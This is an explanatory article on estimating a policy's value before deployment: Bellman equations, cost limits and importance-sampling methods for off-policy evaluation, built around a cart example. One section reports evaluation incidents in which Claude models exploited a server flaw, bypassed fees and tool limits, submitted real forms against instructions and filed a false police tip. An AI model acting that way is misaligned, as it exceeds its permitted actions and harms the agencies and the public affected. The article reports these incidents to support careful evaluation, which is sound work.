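# Policy value: estimating a policy's expected cumulative reward before it is deployed

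## What the value of a policy is and why it is estimated before use

A policy is a decision rule, and its value is the total reward it collects, on average, over one complete run. The concept belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program makes a sequence of decisions and receives a numerical reward after each one. The underlying mathematical framework, the Markov decision process, grew out of operations research in the 1950s. Engineers and researchers now use it for pricing, stock control, driving, power grids and software agents that work on websites. In each of these settings, people eventually consider replacing the current policy with a new one, and they want to know the new policy's value before they deploy it.

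### Runs, rewards and returns

A *state* describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that also knowing the past would not improve predictions of what comes next. An *action* is a choice available in a state. A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action, the environment returns a reward and moves, perhaps at random, to a new state. A *trajectory*, τ, is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run.

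In a simple example, a cart makes two moves and then stops. A slow move earns a reward of 1. A fast move earns 2 but has a 10% chance of causing a collision, which does not end the run. The state is the number of moves left, because nothing else that affects the future changes during a run. The cart's policy has one setting, the probability *p* of choosing the fast move. All the owner's records come from runs under the current policy, *p* = 0.2, which is called the *logging policy*. The owner is considering replacing it with a *candidate policy*, *p* = 0.5.

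The *return* is the sum of the rewards along one trajectory. Its general form has a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards, and a horizon *T*, the number of steps in the run:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_t .$$

With γ = 0.9, the cart's second reward would be multiplied by 0.9. Discounting matters most in runs that go on indefinitely, where an undiscounted sum might grow without limit. The cart makes only two moves, so this example uses γ = 1, and the return is the sum of the two rewards.

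Different runs of the same policy give different returns, because the policy chooses at random and the environment may respond at random. The value of the policy is the expectation over all of them:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\left[R(\tau)\right],$$

where $p_\pi$ is the probability distribution over trajectories when π chooses the actions. For the cart, the whole distribution fits in a small table.

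| Moves | Return | Probability under the logging policy | Probability under the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow, slow | 2 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| slow, fast | 3 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| fast, slow | 3 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| fast, fast | 4 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| **Value** | | **2.4** | **3.0** |

Each move earns 1 + *p* on average, so the value is 2(1 + *p*) for any *p*. The two policies can produce the same four sequences of moves, with the same returns. Only the probabilities differ, so an analyst can sometimes reweight the runs of one policy to estimate the value of another.

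*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to language models that carry out tasks over many turns. In its shopping example, the model reads the current web page and its instructions, and its action is a piece of text such as a search query or a click on a button. The model never sees the full state of the website, so it acts on the history of pages and actions so far. This history plays the role that the state plays in the earlier cart example. The value is still the expected return over the trajectories that the policy produces.

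### Value functions and the Bellman equation

J(π) is one number for a whole run, but most methods compute or estimate it using values for each point in the run. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines the two standard ones. The *state value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state *s* onward when π chooses every action. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from *s* when the first action is *a*, whether or not π would choose it, and π chooses all later actions. Reinforcement learning researchers distinguish *policy evaluation*, which finds these values for a fixed policy, from *control*, which searches for the best policy.

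The Bellman equation ties the value of one state to the values of the states that can follow it. In words: the value of a state is the reward that the policy expects to earn on the next step, plus the discounted value of wherever it then lands. In symbols,

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big],$$

where *r*(*s*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward and *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The expression in square brackets is $Q^\pi(s,a)$. Averaging $V^\pi$ over the possible starting states gives J(π).

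For the cart, we apply the equation starting from the last move. With one move left, the candidate chooses slow or fast with equal probability and nothing follows, so the value of that state is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. With two moves left, a slow move is worth 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and a fast move 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. The candidate takes each half the time, so the value is 3.0, which matches the table.

The related Bellman optimality equation takes a maximum over actions where this one averages over the policy's actions. Its solution is the value of the best possible policy, which for the cart is 4, from always driving fast. An analyst who uses it by mistake gets that value instead of the value of the proposed policy. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) uses both forms in one algorithm. The learning step assumes the best available next action, while the evaluation step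 (fitted Q evaluation, a repeated regression on recorded data) assumes the action that the policy under evaluation would take.

If the owner knew *r* and *P*, they could compute J(π) exactly from the Bellman equation. But the owner of a real cart does not know that a fast move has a 10% chance of collision, so they must estimate J(π). Rawat uses this difference to distinguish dynamic programming, which needs the transition probabilities and the reward function, from reinforcement learning, which must rely on sampled steps.

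### Costs, and two meanings of "constrained"

The reward described so far does not include collisions. The owner could subtract a penalty for each one, but would then have to decide how many fast moves a collision is worth. Similarly, someone who designs a controller for a self-driving car may care about safety, comfort and fuel as well as travel time, which are hard to combine into a single number. Le and colleagues address this problem by recording each such quantity separately and putting a limit on it.

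A *cost value* is the expected sum of a separately recorded cost:

$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}c_t\Big].$$

The cost value is a policy value with *c* in place of *r*, so everything above applies to it, including the Bellman equation. For the cart, let *c* be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then 0.1*p* per move and 0.2*p* for the run, which is 0.04 for the logging policy and 0.10 for the candidate. Suppose the owner sets a limit of 0.12 for the run. Any policy with *p* up to 0.6 meets this limit, including the candidate. Always driving fast exceeds it, with a cost value of 0.20.

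This kind of limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it and still have an occasional run with several collisions, if such runs are rare enough. An owner who wants to limit the chance of any collision at all can set a limit on that probability instead, a variant that Le and colleagues also cover. For the candidate, the expected number of collisions (0.10) and the chance of at least one (9.75%) are nearly equal because two collisions almost never happen in one run. On long runs, the two figures can differ greatly.

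"Constrained policy" has a second meaning in the literature, and the two are easy to confuse because they often turn up in the same formula. Here the requirement is that the new policy stay close to an existing one. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single state is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)} .$$

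It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy $\pi$ assigns more probability to actions that the existing policy $\pi_k$ rarely takes.

Achiam and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed a learning method that imposes both requirements at every update. *CSPO* (2026), a later paper on learning under cost limits, sets the method out as a single problem. Among the policies π that satisfy

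$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta ,$$

find the one that promises the largest gain in reward. Here *d* is the cost limit and δ the distance limit. The bar over *D* marks an average over states, and $d_{\pi_k}$ is the distribution of states that the current policy visits. The term $A_C$, the cost advantage, is the extra future cost of taking action *a* now compared with letting the current policy choose. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on the method, describes the second condition as a ball of radius δ around the current policy, the "trust region".

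The left-hand side of the cost condition predicts the new policy's cost value using only quantities from states that the current policy visits. A new policy that behaves very differently will visit other states, and the prediction can then be badly wrong. The distance limit keeps the new policy close enough to the current one for the prediction to be believable, but it doesn't make the new policy safe if the current one is unsafe.

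In the cart example, limiting divergence and limiting cost give different results. The candidate's divergence from the logging policy is about 0.22. If the owner also required a divergence of at most 0.1, the highest permissible setting would be just under *p* = 0.4, and the candidate would fail even though its cost value is within the limit. If the cart had instead been running at *p* = 0.7, with a cost value of 0.14, a new policy with *p* = 0.69 would be extremely close to it but would still break the cost limit. Recorded data can easily come from a policy that violates the constraints, and Le and colleagues explicitly allow for this.

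A cost limit on a policy is hard to check. In ordinary supervised learning, an analyst can test whether a classifier meets a constraint by running it on the training data. But a policy changes which situations arise, so recorded runs of an old policy do not directly show what the new policy's cost would be. Checking the limit therefore requires policy evaluation and is as hard as estimating the reward.

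### Running the policy to find out

A direct way to estimate J(π) is to run the policy *n* times and average the returns. This requires no model of the environment and no correction for data collected by a different policy. If the runs are independent and take place under the conditions of interest, the average converges to the true value as *n* grows. Other estimation methods are therefore judged against this one.

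How far off the average is likely to be depends on the spread of the returns. If *s* is the standard deviation of the *n* observed returns, the standard error of their average is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

and the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval. The 95% describes the procedure. If a tester repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. Any one interval either contains it or does not. The square root makes precision expensive, since halving the error takes four times as many runs.

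Very small trials are misleading. If the candidate and the logging policy are each run once, the candidate scores higher only 56% of the time, and the two tie a third of the time. With 100 runs of the candidate, the standard deviation of about 0.71 gives a standard error of 0.07. If the average were 3.04, an interval of two standard errors on either side would run from 2.90 to 3.18, well above the logging policy's 2.4.

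Suppose that 8 of the same 100 runs include one collision each. The estimated cost value is then 0.08, with an interval from about 0.03 to 0.13. The limit of 0.12 lies inside this interval, so the trial has not shown that the candidate meets it. The candidate's true cost value is 0.02 below the limit. Reducing the interval's half-width to 0.02 would take roughly 900 runs and result in roughly 90 collisions. Even then, the top of the interval would fall below the limit only about half the time.

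Short trials can also make a policy look safer than it is. The candidate has about a one-in-eight chance of completing 20 runs without a collision. The observed costs are then all zero, so their standard deviation is zero and the formula above gives an interval of zero width around a cost of zero. An owner who trusted that interval would wrongly conclude that the candidate's expected cost is exactly zero.

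None of this does any harm in a simulator. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally controlled the process that generates their data, and could easily produce millions of trajectories from the policy under study. A simulated cart can finish 900 runs in a moment, but the same runs on a warehouse floor would include 90 real collisions.

### A trial is already an execution

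A trial run in the real environment executes the policy, so its actions have real effects even if the run is called a test. Liu and colleagues make this point about language-model agents, where every live run draws on a budget of paid model calls and may have irreversible side effects.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by the AI company Anthropic on 9 October 2026, gives recent examples. It describes what Anthropic's Claude models did on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around a token or fee requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade a web tool's limits.

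Several of the testers had tried to keep the trial harmless. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one evaluation gave an unreleased research model a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several times, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page.

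In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July 2026, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was about the homicide and had a form for tips. The tip mentioned someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although, as Search Engine Journal points out, the page described no suspect. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The department learned of it only in October, when Anthropic contacted it.

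Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", and nothing in the published details contradicts that. There are too few cases to estimate how often trial runs do harm, but they show that a trial can reach outside its intended bounds through ordinary failures, such as a page that does not load or an instruction with a gap in it. In the Philadelphia case, the protection that worked was the recipients' spam filter.

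A tester can be wrong about which environment the policy is in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

Anthropic responded by restricting live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* (2026). It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. Outside pressure also discourages live trials. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reported that Trump administration officials now required AI companies to notify affected parties and address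 security incidents involving their models.

An average over runs on a frozen copy of the web accurately estimates the policy's value on that copy, but its value on the live web may differ because the pages and failures there are different. All alternatives to a live trial have some version of this gap. *Off-policy evaluation* starts from records of another policy and must account for the fact that the candidate would have acted differently. A simulator, whether hand-built or learned from data, lets the candidate choose its own actions, but in an imitation of the environment. Liu and colleagues combine the two approaches by training a model of the environment on recorded trajectories and then letting the new agent and the model take turns, so that the agent never interacts with the real environment.

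### Three uses of an estimate

Whether an estimate is good enough depends on what it will be used for. The hundred trial runs of the cart were more than enough to show that the candidate earns more than the logging policy, and they gave the candidate's value to within about 0.14, but they did not show whether it meets the cost limit. Evidence that a method works well for one of these three uses does not show that it works well for the others.

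*Comparing policies* is the least demanding use of value estimates. Only the order matters, so an error that affects all the policies equally does no harm. A method that overstates every value by 0.5 would give 2.9 for the logging policy and 3.5 for the candidate, which is still the right order. Liu and colleagues focus their results on accurate rankings, which are the right evidence for choosing among several agents. But a ranking doesn't show whether the top policy is acceptable, since every policy on the list might exceed the cost limit.

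*Predicting a level* requires the estimate itself to be accurate, so an equal error across all policies matters here even though it doesn't change their ranking. If the cart's owner promises customers 3.5 units per run based on that same inflated estimate, the cart will deliver a seventh less than promised.

A candidate *passes a gate* if its estimates meet thresholds fixed in advance. If it passes, it is executed; otherwise the *baseline policy*, the one now in use, stays in place. For the cart, the baseline is the logging policy, and a sensible gate would require a value above 2.4 and a cost value of at most 0.12. The estimates must be more accurate when the true values are closer to the thresholds. A policy that always drives fast has a cost value of 0.20, so even a crude method should reject it. The candidate's cost value, 0.10, is much closer to the limit, so the method must be much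 more accurate.

The direction of the error also matters. The method that adds 0.5 to every value would give an always-slow cart, whose true value is 2.0, an estimate of 2.5, and the gate would replace the baseline with a worse policy. A method that understates cost values by 0.03 would let through a policy with *p* = 0.7, because its true cost value of 0.14 would appear as 0.11. If the method instead overstated costs by 0.03, the gate would refuse the candidate, and the owner would keep earning 2.4 per run instead of 3.0. That refusal would lose reward but cause no collisions. Designers of gates who weigh the two mistakes differently tend to test a cautious confidence bound against the threshold instead of the estimate itself.

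## Mathematical results: reweighting recorded trajectories

The cart's owner has a log of runs at *p* = 0.2 and wants to know the value of a candidate policy with *p* = 0.5. Averaging the recorded returns gives about 2.4, which is the value of the logging policy, because the log contains fewer fast moves than the candidate would make. *Importance sampling* corrects this by weighting each recorded run by how much more or less likely the candidate was to produce it than the logging policy. In *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, Agarwal and Kakade (2019) trace the version for single decisions back at least to the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

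### Why the environment cancels out

Let μ be the logging policy and π the candidate. The probability of a trajectory under the candidate is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$p_\pi(\tau)=P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Under the logging policy, the formula is the same with μ in place of π. The *importance weight* is the ratio of the two probabilities. Every factor that belongs to the environment appears in both, so only the action probabilities remain:

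$$w(\tau)=\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The owner therefore does not need to know how likely a fast move is to cause a collision. That chance is a factor in the probability of a run with a collision under both policies, so it cancels in the ratio.

The proof that the weighted average return is unbiased takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\mu}[w(\tau)R(\tau)]=\sum_\tau p_\mu(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)}\,R(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)R(\tau)=J(\pi).$$

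If the owner computed the estimate from each of many such logs, the estimates would average out to the true value. The same proof covers cost values.

For the cart, a fast move has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and a slow move has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its moves.

| Moves | Return | Probability in the log | Weight | Probability × weight × return |
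|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow, slow | 2 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| slow, fast | 3 | 0.16 | 1.5625 | 0.75 |
| fast, slow | 3 | 0.16 | 1.5625 | 0.75 |
| fast, fast | 4 | 0.04 | 6.25 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | | **1** | | **3.0** |

The total is the candidate's value. A third of it comes from the 4% of runs with two fast moves, so the estimate depends heavily on how many of those runs the log happens to contain.

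### What the proof assumes

The sum in the proof covers only trajectories that the logging policy can produce. It equals J(π) if the logging policy has some chance of taking each action the candidate would take, a condition called *overlap*. Overlap can hold even when an action is extremely rare in the log, but the estimate, though unbiased, may then be useless in practice.

The owner must also know the logging policy's action probabilities. If they believe the cart ran at *p* = 0.25 when it ran at 0.2, the weights become 2 and 0.667, and the expected estimate falls from 3.0 to 2.49. The error compounds with each move, so on a 20-move run with a true value of 30, the expected estimate would be about 7. Correct weights average 1, so an average well below 1 in a large log suggests that the weights are wrong. When nobody recorded the probabilities, analysts estimate them from the data. *Variational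 Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), which combines logs from several policies, reports that estimated probabilities increased the errors and sometimes changed which method ranked first.

Reweighting can also fail when whoever chose the recorded actions used information missing from the log. Suppose a human operator drove fast only when the aisle was empty, but the log doesn't record whether it was. The recorded fast moves would have few collisions, and we couldn't learn how dangerous they are in a busy aisle by reweighting on the recorded state.

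The environment must also stay the same. Agarwal and Kakade point out that the estimate describes what would have happened if the candidate had been running when the data was collected. It predicts future performance only if conditions have not changed. Finally, the analyst must not use the same runs to design the candidate and to evaluate it. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, require this for the estimate to be unbiased and keep separate data for the evaluation.

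### Long runs and effective sample size

When the weights are unequal, a few runs with large weights dominate the average and the other runs contribute little. The weights always average 1, so their mean square measures how unequal they are. For one move of the cart, the mean square is 0.2 × 2.5² + 0.8 × 0.625² = 1.5625. The moves are independent, so the mean square for *T* moves is 1.5625 to the power *T*, which is about 2.4 for 2 moves and 7,500 for 20.

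The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]}.$$

By this measure, 1,000 recorded two-move runs are equivalent to about 410 runs of the candidate. With 20 moves, 1,000 recorded runs are equivalent to about an eighth of one run, and the owner would need about 750,000 recorded runs to match 100 runs of the candidate. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) treats effective sample size as an established diagnostic for weak overlap and tests whether it can rank evaluations by risk in advance.

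A real log can make the problem look milder than it is. A typical 20-move run in the log has 4 fast moves and a weight of 0.02. The 0.26% of runs with 10 or more fast moves carry 59% of the total weight. Nearly two-thirds of the mean square of the weights comes from runs with at least 16 fast moves, which the logging policy produces about once in 70 million runs. A log of 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain none of them, so its weights will seem far more equal than they should. The first formula for effective sample size also can't return a number below 1.

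Rawat found the same problem in a simulated programme of family home visits. The exact variance of the weights rose from 2.8 over 4 steps to 256 over 16 and 5.8 billion over 64. When he estimated these variances from 100,000 simulated runs, his estimate for 64 steps was lower than the one for 32, although the true variance is about 80,000 times larger. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) reports that calculations on long runs often produced numbers too large for the computer to store, and advises strong scepticism about any conclusion drawn when that happens.

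*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gave this problem its usual name, the "curse of horizon". *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the weight of a recorded run shrinks exponentially towards zero as runs get longer, while the variance of the estimate grows exponentially. As a result, most logs give an estimate that is too low, and a rare log gives one that is far too high.

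### Why a policy close to the old one is easier to evaluate

Suppose the candidate is *p* = 0.3. The weights are 1.5 for a fast move and 0.875 for a slow one, so their mean square is 1.0625 per move. Over 20 moves, the mean square grows to only 3.4, compared with 7,500 for *p* = 0.5. A log of 1,000 runs then has an effective sample size of almost 300. Keeping the candidate close to the existing policy can therefore make off-policy evaluation feasible.

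Over 20 moves, the cautious candidate earns a reward of 26, less than the original candidate's 30 but more than the logging policy's 24. Jiang and Li studied the same compromise between reward and ease of evaluation by mixing the candidate with the logging policy in different proportions. A larger share of the logging policy tends to make evaluation easier, but it loses more of the improvement when the candidate is good.

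The usual distance limit does not guarantee manageable weights. Suppose the logging policy takes some action once in a million moves and the candidate takes it once in a hundred. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, well below the 0.22 between the cart's original two policies. But the mean squared weight for a single move is about 101, because the rare action has a weight of 10,000. The variance of the weights equals the chi-squared divergence, which is much more sensitive than the KL divergence to actions that are rare in the log. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) notes that the chi-squared divergence can be infinite even for Gaussian policies, which choose a number such as a speed from a bell curve. This happens, for example, when the candidate's bell curve has at least twice the variance of the logging policy's.

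### Three ways to tame the weights

*Per-decision importance sampling* removes factors that have no bearing on a reward. The first reward of a run cannot depend on the second move, so its weight should include only the first move:

$$\hat J_{\text{PD}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\left[\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_k^i\mid s_k^i)}{\mu(a_k^i\mid s_k^i)}\right]r_t^i .$$

The estimate remains unbiased and usually becomes more precise.

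*Weighted importance sampling*, also called normalised importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. If every run returned 3, the normalised estimate would always be 3, while the ordinary estimate would still vary with the average weight in the log. The normalised estimate is biased towards the logging policy, but the bias shrinks as the log grows. With a single recorded run, the weight cancels and the estimate is that run's return, whatever the candidate policy. An analyst can also normalise the per-decision weights at each step, which Jiang and Li describe as the version generally considered most practical.

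*Capped importance sampling* replaces any weight above a chosen limit with the limit. Agarwal and Kakade also mention a variant that drops runs whose weights exceed the limit. Both methods reduce the variance by correcting less for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the one that recorded the data.

The table shows what each method would do with 100 recorded two-move runs of the cart. The figures for the normalised methods are large-sample approximations.

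| Method | Expected estimate (true value 3.00) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Run the candidate itself 100 times | 3.00 | 0.07 |
| Whole-trajectory weights | 3.00 | 0.48 |
| Whole-trajectory weights, capped at 5 | 2.80 | 0.39 |
| Per-decision weights | 3.00 | 0.36 |
| Whole-trajectory weights, normalised | 2.99 | 0.13 |
| Per-decision weights, normalised | 2.99 | 0.10 |

Normalising clearly gives the best trade-off here. Capping is a poor choice because a cap of 2 would lower the expected estimate to 2.32, below the baseline's value. Capping also understates costs. With a cap of 5, a policy with *p* = 0.7 would have an expected cost estimate of 0.08, although its true cost value of 0.14 is over the limit.

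Per-decision weighting can have a higher variance than whole-trajectory weighting. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill constructed two-step problems where this happens, with variances of 0.245 and 0.12 respectively in one case. The per-decision estimate is a sum with one term for each step. Each term varies less by itself, but the terms can be correlated in a way that makes the sum vary more. They also showed that the variance of per-decision weighting avoids exponential growth only under restrictive conditions. One sufficient condition is that the largest one-step weight times the discount factor is at most 1. For the cart, that would require a discount factor of 0.4 or less, which would make rewards a few moves ahead almost worthless.

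Normalising cannot help if the log has almost no relevant runs. Rawat illustrates this with 12 recorded runs from an engine-replacement problem, each with four decisions. The logging policy chose at random between keeping and replacing the engine, and the candidate follows a fixed rule. Only one run matches all four of the candidate's choices, so it has a weight of 16 and the others have a weight of zero. The ordinary estimate is 2.97, the normalised estimate is 2.22, and the true value is 2.05. The normalised estimate is close only because the matching run was fairly typical. With ten decisions per run, the normalised estimate was undefined for 21 of 40 simulated logs because the weights added up to zero.

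### Weighting visits to states

In the 20-move cart problem, the whole-trajectory weight of the last reward depends on 19 earlier moves that don't affect that reward. The state is the number of moves left, so both policies pass through the same states. The owner could therefore weight each reward by 2.5 or 0.625, according to the move that earned it, and ignore the rest of the run. With 1,000 recorded runs, this gives a standard error of 0.25 on a value of 30, compared with a theoretical standard error of 99 for whole-trajectory weighting.

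In most problems the policies do not visit the same states equally often, so the weight needs a second factor:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s_t)}{d_t^{\mu}(s_t)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\,r_t\right],$$

where $d_t^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability that the candidate is in state *s* at step *t*. The long product has gone, but the analyst must now estimate $d_t^{\pi}$ without any runs of the candidate.

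In *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, Xie, Ma and Wang (2019) estimate how often the candidate policy would reach each state, one step at a time. The distribution of starting states is the same for every policy, so they can reweight the recorded first moves by their one-step ratios to estimate how often the candidate would reach each second state. They use that estimate and the recorded second moves to do the same for the third state, and so on. They prove that the mean squared error grows at most with the cube of the number of steps, provided that the log is large enough, the one-step and state ratios are bounded, and the logging policy can reach every state the candidate can reach.

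For processes that run indefinitely, Liu, Tang and colleagues use a balance condition: in the long run, the candidate policy must visit each state as often as it enters that state from the states before it. They search for state weights that satisfy this condition, using a second function to detect violations. In their example, the states form a ring, and the logging policy mostly moves clockwise while the candidate mostly moves anticlockwise. Whole-trajectory weights become extremely large because the policies disagree at nearly every step. But both policies visit every state equally often, so the correct state weight is 1 everywhere. In *Off-Policy Estimation for Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Mousavi and Li (2020) describe a later method based on the same principle, which they found more accurate than the alternatives they tried on three standard control problems.

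State-visit weights can greatly reduce variance and error. In Rawat's home-visit simulation at 64 steps, the variance was 6.3 for the state ratio and 5.8 billion for the trajectory weight. With 500 recorded runs, the typical error was 285% of the true value for whole-trajectory weights, 206% for per-decision weights, 29% for normalised weights and 13% for state-visit weights.

All of this assumes that the recorded state is complete. Suppose that each fast move heats the cart's brakes, hot brakes make later collisions more likely, and nobody records the temperature. Two carts with five moves left then look identical in the log, even if one has driven fast all the way. State-visit weighting would estimate the candidate's late collisions mostly from carts with cool brakes, and would understate them. Whole-trajectory weighting would remain unbiased because it uses the full history of moves. However,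 Jiang and Li proved a lower bound on the variance of every unbiased estimator when the analyst does not assume a complete state, and the bound contains the same squared products of weights. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that doubly robust methods, which combine weights with a learned value function, generally have the same exponential growth in variance in this setting.

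State weights can also be large. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes imprecise if the candidate policy often visits state-action pairs that are rare in the log. A cruder method omits the state ratio. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found whole-trajectory weights impractical for sequences of 256 steps and used one-step weights clipped between 0.1 and 10. These weights correct for the current choice but not for the different states the new policy would lead to, so they are better suited to rough comparisons than to deciding whether to deploy a policy.

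### Deterministic logs and new actions

Importance sampling can handle a deterministic candidate policy, as in the engine example, but not a deterministic logging policy. Suppose the cart had always driven slowly. Every recorded run is then slow, slow, with a return of 2. Each run has a weight of 0.25 because the candidate produces that sequence a quarter of the time. The estimate is 0.5 instead of 3.0, and collecting more runs does not change it.

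*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, in which the estimate is too low by exactly the reward that the candidate would earn from choices the logging policy never makes. The same applies to costs. The cart's estimated cost value would be zero because the log contains no collisions, so a gate based only on estimated costs would approve any policy. The average weight of 0.25 does show that three-quarters of the candidate's behaviour is missing from the log.

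The missing information has to come from another source. Tanaka and colleagues use the variation in what users click on websites that show ranked lists, where the system may always show the same list. Their method weights each click by the ratio of its probability under the new ranking policy to its probability under the old one. In their toy example, only the logged ranking, one of six, has a usable weight, but all three items on it have usable click weights (0.69, 0.78 and 2.4). The method is unbiased if every item that users might click under the new policy also has some chance of a click under the old one, and if an item's value after a click does not depend on the other items shown. The click probabilities must come from a model, and errors in their ratios bias the result.

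A new action, such as a newly approved drug, is harder to evaluate because the log has no data on it in any situation. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) uses records from other places, such as hospitals that already use the drug. It splits the expected reward into a part that similar hospitals share and a part specific to each hospital. It estimates the shared part by reweighting the pooled records and the specific part by regression on the local records. Because the local records don't include the new drug, they can't show how its effect differs locally. The estimate for that drug therefore depends on the assumption that the hospitals are similar enough, which the local data cannot test.

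### Choosing the policy that collects the data

If an organisation knows in advance that it will evaluate new policies, it can choose a logging policy that makes the evaluation easier. Agarwal and Kakade suggest that if the candidate is known, the logger should follow it with some fixed probability. If that probability is a half, no one-step weight can exceed 2. But the candidate then runs half the time before its value has been estimated, which a deployment gate is supposed to prevent.

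Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, worked out the best choice for single decisions with yes-or-no rewards, such as whether a user plays a recommended song. If the designer knows nothing about the candidate or the rewards, choosing every action equally often gives the best worst case. If the designer knows both, each action's probability should be proportional to

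$$\pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{\Pr(\text{reward}\mid a,x)},$$

where *x* is the situation. Actions that the candidate favours and that often pay off contribute most to the variance, so they deserve the most data. With such a log, the estimate is more accurate than one from running the candidate itself for the same number of trials. In one simulation with 10,000 possible actions, 1,000 records from a policy that focused on 10 promising actions were as informative as 100,000 records from uniform choice. That policy was chosen to suit the candidate, which also used the 10 best actions. A candidate that used other actions would have found no overlap in the log.

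The designer rarely knows the rewards exactly, and Douglas and colleagues show that relying on noisy predictions of them increases the variance. To counter this, they pull the predictions towards their average. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, consider problems with many steps, where a logging policy tuned in a simulator may perform poorly in reality. Their algorithm pits the logging policy against an adversary that alters the simulator, within limits, to make the estimate as imprecise as possible. In their experiments, the resulting policies were less sensitive to changes in the environment than those from earlier methods.

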